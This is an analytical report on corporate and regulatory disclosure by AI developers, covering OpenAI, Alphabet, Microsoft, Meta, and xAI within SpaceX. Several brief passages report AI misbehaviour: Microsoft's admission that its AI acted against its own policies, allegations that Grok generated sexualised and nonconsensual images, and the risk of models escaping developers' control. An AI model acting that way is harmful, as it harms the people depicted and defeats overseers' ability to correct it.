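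OpenAI Group therefore has two separate duties to report on its mission. The agreements require a report to the public every year, while section 366 requires one to stockholders every two years. California's agreement requires the public report to cover progress toward the mission but does not specify any other content, whereas section 366 requires objectives, standards, facts and an assessment. OpenAI could satisfy both duties with one yearly document containing all four elements, but it does not have to.

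The agreement gives no date for the first public report. If the first year runs from the restructuring, the report was due around 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain checked in September. Outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI publishes the report, whereas they cannot see whether it sends a statement that goes only to stockholders.

California's attorney general receives much more than the public does.

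| Subject | What California's attorney general gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the mission | Access to OpenAI Group's senior staff every quarter and to Foundation directors twice a year, with timely information | A report at least once a year |
| Powers of the Safety and Security Committee | The contract that gives the committee its approval right, and advance notice of material changes to its authority | The outline in the agreement |
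| Change of control, or of OpenAI Group's mission | At least 21 days' written notice with all material facts, before the Foundation consents | No advance notice |
| The Foundation's principles for OpenAI Group | The same document as the public | The OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI Group must publish |

The OpenAI Charter in the table is the 2018 statement of principles, not the certificate of incorporation. The attorney general can also hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review a proposed change of control or mission. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes too.

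Several important documents remain private. One is the Foundation board's September 2024 resolution on the powers of its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model. Another is the agreement on the staff and technology that OpenAI Group must provide to the Foundation without charge. Not For Private Gain also found no public confirmation that OpenAI Group had set up the three committees of independent directors that the agreements require, or of who sits on them.

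Not For Private Gain wanted the first public report to cover eight topics, including how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", how often the committee has delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive an IPO. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so its list reflects a critic's priorities, but OpenAI could answer most of the questions with a few facts and without revealing trade secrets.

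Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He gave no details of when or why the committee used its power.

The same lawsuit, between two of OpenAI's founders, revealed some of Altman's business interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites court papers showing that he held more than $2 billion in stakes across roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. If OpenAI Group were a listed company rather than a private one, it would have to report significant dealings of this kind to investors every year.

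The attorneys general can enforce the agreements. California's attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the California agreement alone. But that agreement applies only to its two parties, so a member of the public probably could not sue to get the annual report.

### The unpublished draft S-1

Outsiders would learn far more about OpenAI's business from its draft S-1 than from either report on its mission. The company announced the draft on 8 June 2026 but had not decided when to list, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported.

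Six months later the draft is still not public. OpenAI is too large for the lighter rules that apply to emerging growth companies, so its prospectus would normally have to include three years of audited income and cash flow statements. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, expected the filing to make the company's "secretive financials" public, but OpenAI's decision to wait has delayed that.

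### A $20 billion difference in leaked revenue

Without audited accounts, public discussion of OpenAI's finances depends on what insiders tell reporters. In September 2026 the press widely reported that the company had annualised revenue of $70 billion. The following month, Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) put it at about $50 billion. Sources told Axios that the higher figure was adjusted to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

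Both figures could come from the same sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes $20 to OpenAI. OpenAI could count either the $100 or the $20 as revenue. In audited accounts, the choice depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. A leaked figure may follow either method, and the person who leaks it may not say which.

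"Annualised revenue" adds another uncertainty. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it will be well above the last twelve months' revenue. US accounting rules do not define the term, and companies can differ in which sales they include.

The annualised figures can be checked against revenue for a completed quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which is $40 billion a year at that rate. Growth during the quarter could easily explain an annualised figure of $50 billion by its end, but $70 billion makes sense only with the broader way of counting. The quarterly figure is also unaudited, so this comparison shows only that two leaks are consistent with each other.

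Leaked figures can therefore show roughly how large OpenAI is. They are much less useful for comparing it with a competitor or calculating its growth, unless the reader knows that the figures being compared count sales the same way. An investor who compared $70 billion with an earlier figure that left out most partner sales would have mistaken the change in counting method for growth.

### Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

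Listed companies that invest in a private company may have to disclose information about it in their own accounts. Microsoft's filings are the most useful for learning about OpenAI. By late 2025 they showed that Microsoft had invested $11.6 billion and promised at least $1.4 billion more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). The newspaper drew on work by the accounting researchers Francine McKenna and Olga Usvyatsky, who found that Microsoft had for the first time disclosed its revenue-sharing agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

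Microsoft's accounts also make it possible to estimate OpenAI's losses. Microsoft has influence over OpenAI but does not control it, and accounting rules generally require an investor in that position to use the equity method. Each quarter, the investor adds its share of the other company's profit to its own results, or subtracts its share of the loss. A reader can reverse the calculation:

OpenAI's loss ≈ Microsoft's share of the loss ÷ the fraction of OpenAI that Microsoft owns

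For July to September 2025, Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. Its stake was about 27 per cent when OpenAI restructured that October. Dividing 3.1 by 0.27 gives a loss of about $11.5 billion for OpenAI in three months.

That figure depends on two numbers that are open to question, the $3.1 billion and the 27 per cent. The $3.1 billion is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's loss after Microsoft's tax saving, so the share before tax was larger, at about $4.1 billion if the saving was about 25 per cent. Microsoft's stake during the quarter is also uncertain, because the 27 per cent reflects OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft put its stake at 32.5 per cent without those rounds.

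| Microsoft's share of the loss | Stake assumed | Implied loss at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion, after tax | 27% | $11.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | 27% | $15.2 billion |
| $4.1 billion, before tax | 32.5% | $12.6 billion |

The true figure was probably between $12 billion and $15 billion, because the equity method starts from the investor's share before the investor's own tax. The well-known estimate of $11.5 billion is close to this range partly by luck. It uses a loss that is too small and a stake that may also be too small, and these two errors would partly offset each other.

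Another assumption behind all three estimates is that OpenAI divided its losses in proportion to ownership. Before the restructuring, investors held rights to capped profits instead of ordinary shares, and their contracts could have divided losses differently. The estimates also depend on Microsoft having recorded its full share of OpenAI's results for the same three months. The equity method allows a delay, and an investor normally stops recording losses once they have reduced the book value of its investment to zero, unless it has promised more money.

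Even a perfect estimate of OpenAI's net loss would not show how much cash it spent, because a net loss can include large changes in the value of financial contracts that involve no cash payment at the time. The Next Web's figures for the same quarter of 2026 include an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion. Because that figure leaves out some costs, comparing it with an estimated net loss for 2025 would not show whether OpenAI's finances had improved.

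The method failed in the next quarter. For October to December 2025, Microsoft reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI. The same division would wrongly give OpenAI a profit of about $28 billion. The gain came from the restructuring, which changed the size and book value of Microsoft's stake. The March 2026 funding round changed the ownership percentages again. To estimate OpenAI's losses for a later quarter, a reader would first have to remove any such one-off gains and find Microsoft's new stake.

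Microsoft's quarterly reports are still among the best financial evidence about OpenAI. They appear within weeks of the quarter's end, and Microsoft's executives are legally responsible for them. An auditor reviews the quarterly figures lightly and audits the annual ones. But Microsoft decides how much detail to give about OpenAI based on what matters to its own investors. Microsoft is so large that it may need only a few lines to report even a loss of several billion dollars.

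SoftBank, a Japanese listed company and another large investor in OpenAI, records its stake at fair value, an estimate of what the stake would sell for. Its results therefore reflect OpenAI's valuation rather than OpenAI's profits. For July to September 2025, SoftBank reported a net profit of about ¥2.5 trillion, largely because its OpenAI investment had risen in value. Microsoft recorded its $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI for the same three months. Both results were consistent with the accounting rules, because new investors were willing to pay more for OpenAI's shares even as the company lost billions.

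Amazon and Alphabet also reported large gains in their filings as Anthropic's valuation rose before it listed. Amazon's gain for that quarter was $9.5 billion before tax.

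## Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: AI laboratories inside listed companies

Microsoft's accounts are among the best evidence about OpenAI's finances, but they contain much less about the AI models that Microsoft builds itself. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports a net gain of $6.5 billion from its investments in OpenAI in the year to June 2026, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the year before, and has no equivalent line for the company's own AI work.

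Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs train the main models of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but outsiders cannot buy shares in the laboratories themselves. The listed parent company must report for the whole group. How much the public learns about a laboratory therefore depends on the rules for dividing up a group's accounts, describing its risks and reporting sudden events.

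### Where the laboratories' costs appear

A listed company must report revenue and profit separately for each of its main segments. US accounting rules define segments by how the company is managed. A part of the business normally counts as a segment if it can earn revenue and the company's chief executive regularly reviews its separate financial figures to judge its performance and allocate money. The company must generally report a segment separately once it reaches 10 per cent of the group's revenue, profit or assets. A research unit that mainly serves the rest of the company can fall outside the definition of a segment however much it spends, because it sells little of its own.

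The argument for the rule is that it lets investors see the business as its managers see it, without requiring the company to prepare figures just for outsiders. But a company also influences what it has to publish when it decides how to organise its internal reports.

**Alphabet** has three segments: Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, a collection of smaller businesses such as the driverless car company Waymo. It reported DeepMind in Other Bets until the end of 2022, then moved it out of all three segments. Alphabet now reports the costs of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which its *FAQs and General Information* identifies as the former "Corporate Costs, Unallocated".

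According to Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the category includes the pay of people who develop these models and the computing they use. It also includes philanthropy, shared finance and legal costs, some fines and settlements, severance pay, and the cost of giving up offices. Alphabet also leaves gains and losses on currency hedges out of its segments, so a reader must remove them from the operating loss to find the costs.

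| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, Alphabet-level activities | 9,186 | 10,541 | 16,760 |
| Hedging gain or loss | +236 | +211 | −127 |
| Costs | 9,422 | 10,752 | 16,633 |

Costs rose by 55 per cent in 2025. Alphabet describes the category as primarily shared AI research and development, so AI probably explains most of the increase. Growth accelerated during the year, and the category's fourth-quarter loss was $5.9 billion, against $2.8 billion a year earlier. The 2023 figure is a poor baseline for measuring growth because the category includes severance and Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs that year.

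Model development costs in this category were at most $16.6 billion, but Alphabet's total spending on AI was higher. Alphabet charges its segments for shared computing, so they bear the cost of running models for users and customers. New data centres add to costs only gradually, through depreciation. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment in 2025 but does not divide that sum among its segments, because it does not use asset figures to evaluate them. Its research and development expense, $61.1 billion, covers the whole group and rose partly because of a compensation charge at Waymo.

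A reader therefore cannot work out Google DeepMind's budget, how much of it is spent on staff and on computing, or how much pays for safety research. A safety team's annual budget of $100 million would be less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's operating income. DeepMind's British company files separate accounts, but they cover only that company.

**Microsoft** spreads its AI costs across its three segments: Productivity and Business Processes (including Office and LinkedIn), Intelligent Cloud (including Azure), and More Personal Computing (including Windows, Xbox and Bing). It generally divides shared spending on AI infrastructure and training in proportion to each segment's gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells.

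In the year to June 2026 those margins were $115.0 billion, $79.9 billion and $30.6 billion. If Microsoft applied the method exactly to a training run costing $1 billion, it would charge about $510 million to the segment with Office, $354 million to the one with Azure and $136 million to the one with Windows and Xbox. The last charge would apply even if nobody ever used the model in a game. Outsiders cannot work back to the cost of the training run, because they see only each segment's total expenses.

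Microsoft also divides its revenue into ten product lines, none of them for AI. In an April earnings release, however, Microsoft (2026) put the annual revenue run rate of its AI business above $37 billion, up 123 per cent in a year. Xbox, which brought in $21.8 billion in the latest financial year, and LinkedIn, which brought in $19.8 billion, each have their own line. Microsoft counts AI sales in other lines, such as those for Azure and Office, so a reader cannot add them to the total or subtract them to see the rest of the business.

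Microsoft's research and development expense was $35.6 billion, up 9 per cent. It includes AI training, work on every other product and some write-downs at Xbox. On 2 September 2026 Microsoft issued a notice about its segments for the new financial year, so later reports may divide the business differently.

**Meta** has two segments. *Meta Platforms Analysis* (2026), an investment analysis based on the company's 10-K for 2025, gives an operating profit of $102.5 billion for Family of Apps, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $19.2 billion on revenue of $2.2 billion.

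Outsiders can thus see what Meta loses on headsets and glasses but not what it spends on Meta Superintelligence Labs, probably because the laboratory's models mostly serve Meta's apps and advertising, so it has little revenue of its own. When Meta published its 2025 results, it expected its Family of Apps segment to drive the growth in expenses in 2026, which suggests that much of the laboratory's cost falls there. That segment's costs were about $96 billion in 2025, so even a very expensive laboratory would be hard to identify within the total. Meta also forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 and attributed the growth to the laboratory and its core business together.

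A unit's size or lack of profit does not prevent a company from reporting it separately. Meta began reporting Reality Labs separately at the end of 2021, when the unit was already losing billions of dollars a year. Meta could also voluntarily publish figures for its AI laboratory, since the accounting rules set only a minimum for disclosure.

### What the companies write about AI risks

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, covers risk factors. It requires a company to describe the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain how each could affect the company. It discourages listing risks that would apply equally to any business. If the risk factor section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

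The section is about 15 pages long in Alphabet's and Microsoft's filings, and about 35 in Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025), which covers 2024. The average for Fortune 500 companies is 13 pages, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2025), a study of AI in 10-K filings.

Alphabet's main passage on harm from AI is only two paragraphs long. It lists harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and publicity rights, defamation, and risks to privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. Alphabet adds that it may not find or fix every problem before it arises. Meta's list for 2024 is similar but adds misinformation and "toxicity", or abusive output.

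Microsoft goes further, warning that its models and training methods may be flawed, that people may come to depend on AI companions in harmful ways, and that agents (AI systems that act on their own) may need human oversight. It also warns separately that customers or criminals may misuse its AI products and that its attempts to stop them may fail.

None of these passages mentions loss of control, in which developers can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. Microsoft comes closest, as it remarks on agents and refers generally to incidents that harm society.

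This omission is weak evidence of what the companies believe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, covers both kinds of danger, so people at Alphabet have considered them. Alphabet's lawyers may regard a catastrophe as too remote to be material, or think that broad phrases already cover it. Someone who read only the 10-K would not learn that Google DeepMind tests for these dangers.

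The most important change since 2023 is that Microsoft now says its AI has had unintended consequences. Its 10-K for the year to June 2023 described them as a possibility. In 2026 it wrote that "we have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" such cases, including AI that operated against Microsoft's responsible AI policies, but it gave no examples, dates or numbers. The warnings about agents and companions were also added after 2023.

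Alphabet's list of harms has changed less since its 10-K for 2023, but its account of regulation has grown. The filing for 2025 names the European Union's AI Act and the laws on advanced models that California and New York passed in 2025. Alphabet presents them as possible sources of cost and liability, as Item 105 encourages.

### Studies of AI risk factors

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* covers more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 companies across five years. The researchers searched the filings for AI terms and examined the disclosures. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Companies cited legal and competitive risks most often, but paid growing attention to fraud, cyberattacks and the technical limits of AI. Many disclosures were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing to reduce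 the risk.

The Conference Board, a business research group, found a higher figure among the large companies in the S&P 500. In October 2025 it reported that 72 per cent of them disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern.

Both studies show how quickly AI entered these filings, but counting mentions is a poor way to measure candour, because a company that copies a standard paragraph from a competitor counts the same as one that describes a real failure. The finding that many disclosures are generic is more useful here, and Alphabet's two paragraphs are good examples.

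### Whether risk factors are more than boilerplate

Companies have a legal reason to write long lists of vague dangers. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects them from many private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they accompany the forecasts with meaningful warnings. Alphabet cites the Act near the start of its 10-K and refers readers to its risk factors. A company that warns of everything gains protection, and investors are unlikely to punish it because its competitors publish similar warnings.

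But the Act does not protect false statements about the present or the past. A warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if the company knows that it already has. Two of the three companies in this section have paid money over such warnings.

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges over its risk factor disclosures. The SEC alleged that for more than two years Facebook had presented misuse of its users' data as hypothetical when it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained and misused some of it.

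Alphabet's case concerned an outdated risk warning. In early 2018 the company discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. In its next two quarterly reports, it stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued after the press revealed the flaw, and in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed their claims about those reports to proceed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

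Microsoft now opens its risk factors by cautioning that any past events it mentions are only examples, and that it makes no representation about whether other such events have occurred. This looks like an attempt to prevent the same kind of claim. A court might still find a particular warning misleading, but the caution makes the section less useful to readers, who cannot infer from the word "may" that something has not happened yet.

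The SEC's cases about AI itself have mostly concerned exaggerated claims. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* notes that the agency's former chair, Gary Gensler, repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or making inflated claims about their use of AI. In March 2024 two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not.

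In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking restaurant orders, had misled investors about how much human help the product needed. Presto paid no fine. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers completed most of them by hand.

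These cases show that the SEC will act on false claims about AI, and that even a private company's founder can be charged with misleading investors. They are much weaker evidence that the SEC would punish a large developer for understating a danger. The companies were small, and investigators could settle the main question by checking whether people were doing the work. Proving that a warning about an advanced model was too mild would be much harder.

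The Facebook and Google+ cases are the better guide. If a laboratory found that its model had already caused a serious harm, and the parent continued to describe that harm only as a possibility, investors could make the same argument as in those cases. But they would have to show that the harm was material to a company the size of Alphabet or Meta.

### Events that require a Form 8-K

A parent company has to report an event at its laboratory on Form 8-K only if the event falls under one of the form's items, such as the one for material cybersecurity incidents. The form has no item for a dangerous test result or a model that misbehaves.

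Microsoft's experience shows that the threshold for materiality can be high. In January 2024 it reported in an 8-K that hackers linked to a foreign state had entered company email accounts, and it amended the report in March. The hackers also gained access to some of Microsoft's source code. Yet in its 10-K for 2026, when its revenue was $332 billion, Microsoft stated that it did not believe any risks from cybersecurity threats had materially affected it.

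A company can also change the leadership of its AI laboratory without having to report it, because the 8-K rule on departures covers only directors and a few top officers. Microsoft lists six executive officers in its 10-K, and none has a title that refers to AI. The head of Microsoft AI could probably leave without an 8-K, and the company does not normally have to publish that person's pay.

Companies regularly use Form 8-K to publish their quarterly results. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 29 July, for instance, "furnished" its earnings release instead of "filing" it. Furnishing a release exempts the company from one of the stricter kinds of liability for errors, though the general ban on fraud still applies. Microsoft's $37 billion figure for AI revenue came from a furnished release, so the best number for the size of its AI business appeared outside its audited accounts.

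### Proposals to change the rules

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can only advise, recommended guidance asking companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report on its effects on their operations and customers. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on the existing materiality rules instead. Microsoft's 10-K of July 2026 has a separate item for cybersecurity, which the SEC introduced in 2023, but none for AI.

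Even if the SEC followed the recommendation, the public might learn little about the laboratories. The committee was mainly concerned with how ordinary companies use AI. A parent company could fully describe its board's oversight without publishing a laboratory's budget or test results.

The proposal to replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones has gone further. A company would choose between the two schedules each year by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). PolicyRisk's *SEC Floats Twice-a-Year Reporting to Ease Company Burdens* (2026) gave 6 July as the deadline for public comments.

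If Alphabet switched to semiannual reporting, it could choose whether to publish the loss from Alphabet-level activities for the first and third quarters. Comparing the three companies would also become harder if only one of them switched. The SEC asked for comments on comparability and the timeliness of information, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies in Lieu of Quarterly*.

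Half-yearly reporting would also reduce the number of required risk-factor updates between annual reports from three to one. A company must now disclose in each quarterly report any material changes in its risk factors since its last 10-K. Investors in the Google+ lawsuit obtained a settlement because they could point to two such reports.

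## xAI: from private company to a segment of SpaceX

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were already listed when they built up their AI laboratories. Elon Musk founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023. It was unlisted for most of its history, and what outsiders could learn about it changed at each stage. It was a Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024, then an ordinary private company. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, acquired it in February 2026 and published its figures that May.

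### Nevada's benefit report

Nevada requires more disclosure from a benefit corporation than Delaware does. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), the company must report every year instead of every two years, and it must publish the report. It must send each shareholder a copy within 120 days of the end of its financial year, or together with any other annual report it sends them. It must also post all its benefit reports on its public website or, if it has no website, give a free copy to anyone who asks. The public version can leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information.

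The report must include:

- how the company pursued its public benefit that year, how far it succeeded and what got in the way
- an assessment of its social and environmental performance against an independent body's standard, with the reasons for choosing that standard
- any connection between the company and that body
- the board's opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose.

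The law lets a benefit corporation assess itself, as does the model law that most states followed. The standard the company uses must cover effects on employees, customers, communities and the environment, but it need not include any test of an AI model. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* incorrectly said that an outsider would have to assess xAI every year.

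Members of the public cannot sue over a failure to send or post the report. That right is limited to the company itself, its directors, holders of at least 2 per cent of a class of its shares, holders of at least 5 per cent of its parent company, and anyone its articles or bylaws authorise.

### How xAI's status lapsed unnoticed

Nevada's business portal did not at first show that xAI was a benefit corporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), printed in April of that year, lists X.AI Corp. as an ordinary domestic corporation with for-profit articles filed on 9 March. The public learned of the benefit corporation status from Peterson's article in The Information, *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*.

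xAI gave up the status in May 2024. CNBC revealed this in August 2025, after a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the state filings. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises CNBC's findings, xAI had not delivered any annual benefit reports.

xAI may have missed only one report. If its financial year was the calendar year, its first report was due on 29 April 2024, shortly before it dropped the status. It may not have missed that one either, because the law lets a company wait until it sends shareholders another annual report. The episode is therefore weak evidence that xAI persistently ignored the law, and better evidence that a company can easily leave the regime. Holders of at least two-thirds of each class of shares must approve the change, so some of xAI's investors must have known about it, but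 the law does not require a public announcement.

For about 15 months, people with good reason to check continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation. In its counterclaims against Musk and xAI, filed on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) called X.AI Corp. a Nevada public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) and Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, did the same in May. Anyone could have found the amendment, but only by searching Nevada's records.

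A month after dropping its benefit corporation status, xAI began using dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. The civil rights organisation NAACP later sued it, alleging that it had broken the Clean Air Act. If xAI had remained a benefit corporation, it would have had to assess its environmental performance for 2024 and post the result, probably by the end of April 2025. xAI would have written that assessment itself, but Memphis residents could have compared it with their own observations.

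### The private years

From May 2024, xAI did not have to disclose its purpose or finances to the public, so outsiders relied on leaks and lawsuits. The public learned even the price SpaceX paid for xAI, $250 billion, from a Bloomberg News report.

Outside analysts can sometimes estimate a private company's results well. Before SpaceX published its accounts, PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) used regulatory filings, other public disclosures and commercial data to estimate that the company had revenue of nearly $16 billion in 2025. The prospectus later showed $15.5 billion for the rocket and satellite businesses. But rocket launches are public and satellite operators need licences, while an AI developer's computing bills and subscription sales leave less public evidence. The accuracy of the SpaceX estimate is therefore no reason to trust one for xAI.

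Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced some sworn testimony about xAI. In April 2026 OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk answered that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The next day he confirmed that xAI had not open-sourced its latest models, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

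Chief executives rarely say such things about their own companies in stock market filings. But lawyers ask only what helps their case, and this case concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. The judge told them it was "not a trial on the safety of AI", so the testimony revealed little about how xAI tests its models. Court papers can also contain errors, such as OpenAI's description of xAI's legal form.

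### The prospectus of May 2026

SpaceX's prospectus gave the public its first detailed accounts of xAI, including for years when xAI was private. Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, SpaceX had to restate its past results as if the two companies had always been one business. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes xAI and the social network X in the accounts for all periods, although xAI acquired X in March 2025 and joined SpaceX on 2 February 2026.

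SpaceX reports three segments. These are their results for 2025, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz set them out from the filing:

| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

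The figures agree with other accounts of the filing. SpaceX's *Information Leaflet* (2026), a fact sheet for British investors, gives the same revenue and operating results for Connectivity and Space. Subtracting their revenue from the group's $18.67 billion leaves $3.2 billion for AI. The segments' capital spending adds up to $20.7 billion, the same total as in Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. AI therefore accounted for 61 per cent of the group's capital spending and 17 per cent of its revenue.

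The restated accounts also show how fast the losses grew. Benzinga, citing SpaceX's fact sheet, reported that the AI segment's operating loss was $1.6 billion in 2024 and quadrupled in 2025. The segment lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

The AI segment also includes X's advertising and subscriptions, so these results are not xAI's alone. The whole segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, that was about a third less than Twitter (now X) alone made in the quarter before Musk bought it. X could account for most of the segment's revenue, so $3.2 billion is only an upper limit on what xAI's models earned in 2025. X may also have increased or reduced the segment's operating loss.

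A prospectus is also a sales document. SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, with 93 per cent of that in AI, its segment with the least revenue and the largest loss. It warned that these estimates might be inaccurate.

### Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes

SpaceX's risk factors on Grok are more specific than anything in Alphabet's two paragraphs on harm from AI. They name Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which SpaceX designed to be less reserved. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the warning that these modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". SpaceX told investors that such features could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation.

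By December 2025 SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses from litigation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. A reserve is stronger evidence than a risk factor, because US accounting rules require one when a company considers a loss probable and can reasonably estimate it. Only part of the reserve was for complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, so the $530 million does not measure the cost of that failure.

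Summaries of the filing can make it sound like an admission of harm. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that SpaceX disclosed that Grok had generated nonconsensual explicit images, including of minors. The news report instead describes a warning about what the modes could lead to and a reserve for complaints that allege such images. A reader would need to check the passage itself before citing it as an admission by SpaceX.

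The summary at the front of the risk factors is much less specific about AI. In it, SpaceX warns that building and launching rockets could injure or kill people, but its points about AI concern regulation, competition, the supply of chips and power, and the difficulty of integrating a new business. None of them mentions that a model could escape human control or help someone carry out an attack.

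### An investor group's complaint

SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC about what SpaceX had left out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes three omissions:

- Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March.
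- Musk wrote in a social media post in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".
- SpaceX did not discuss whether it had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, a fall in value that a company must record as a loss.

SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and the SEC declined to discuss a specific company. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already advised investors to be cautious about buying them.

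The complaint about the co-founders is the most persuasive. SpaceX was asking investors to pay mainly for its future in AI, and a reasonable investor might well want to know that most of that business's co-founders had just left. SpaceX mentioned only "changes in personnel", listed among its efforts to integrate the AI business. In its defence, Musk's post was public, and a fact is less likely to be material if investors can already find it elsewhere.

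The argument about impairment is harder to judge because, when one person controls both sides of a merger, the assets generally keep their old book values under US accounting rules instead of being revalued at the deal price. SpaceX would therefore not have recorded xAI at $250 billion, and the business could have lost much of its market value without falling below its book value. Some of those book values might still have been too high, and SpaceX could have settled the matter by explaining whether it had tested for impairment.

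SOC was waiting for the SEC to publish its comments on the registration statement, which could show whether staff had asked about impairment. Shareholders who want to pursue such a question themselves may have to do so in arbitration, which is usually private, because SpaceX's bylaws require it for certain claims. The investors who sued Alphabet over Google+, by contrast, did so in open court. Shareholders also cannot easily replace SpaceX's board, because Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes at the time of the filing.

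### What SpaceX revealed about Anthropic and Cursor

SpaceX's prospectus also disclosed another developer's costs. In May 2026 Anthropic, still a private company, agreed to rent computing power in xAI's data centres, and SpaceX published the main terms within weeks. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, to use about 325,000 Nvidia processors.

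These terms let outsiders work out a price that AI developers rarely publish. The monthly fee comes to about $3,850 per processor, or $5.27 an hour if the processors run all the time, and it also covers storage, networking and other equipment.

The contract would be worth about $44 billion at the full rate from July 2026 to May 2029, but Anthropic did not commit to spending that much, because either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. A reader who saw only the monthly price and the end date would greatly overestimate how much Anthropic had committed to spend.

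SpaceX also disclosed the terms of its deal with Anysphere, the private start-up that makes the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX had an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX ended the option agreement, it would owe Anysphere $10 billion in fees.

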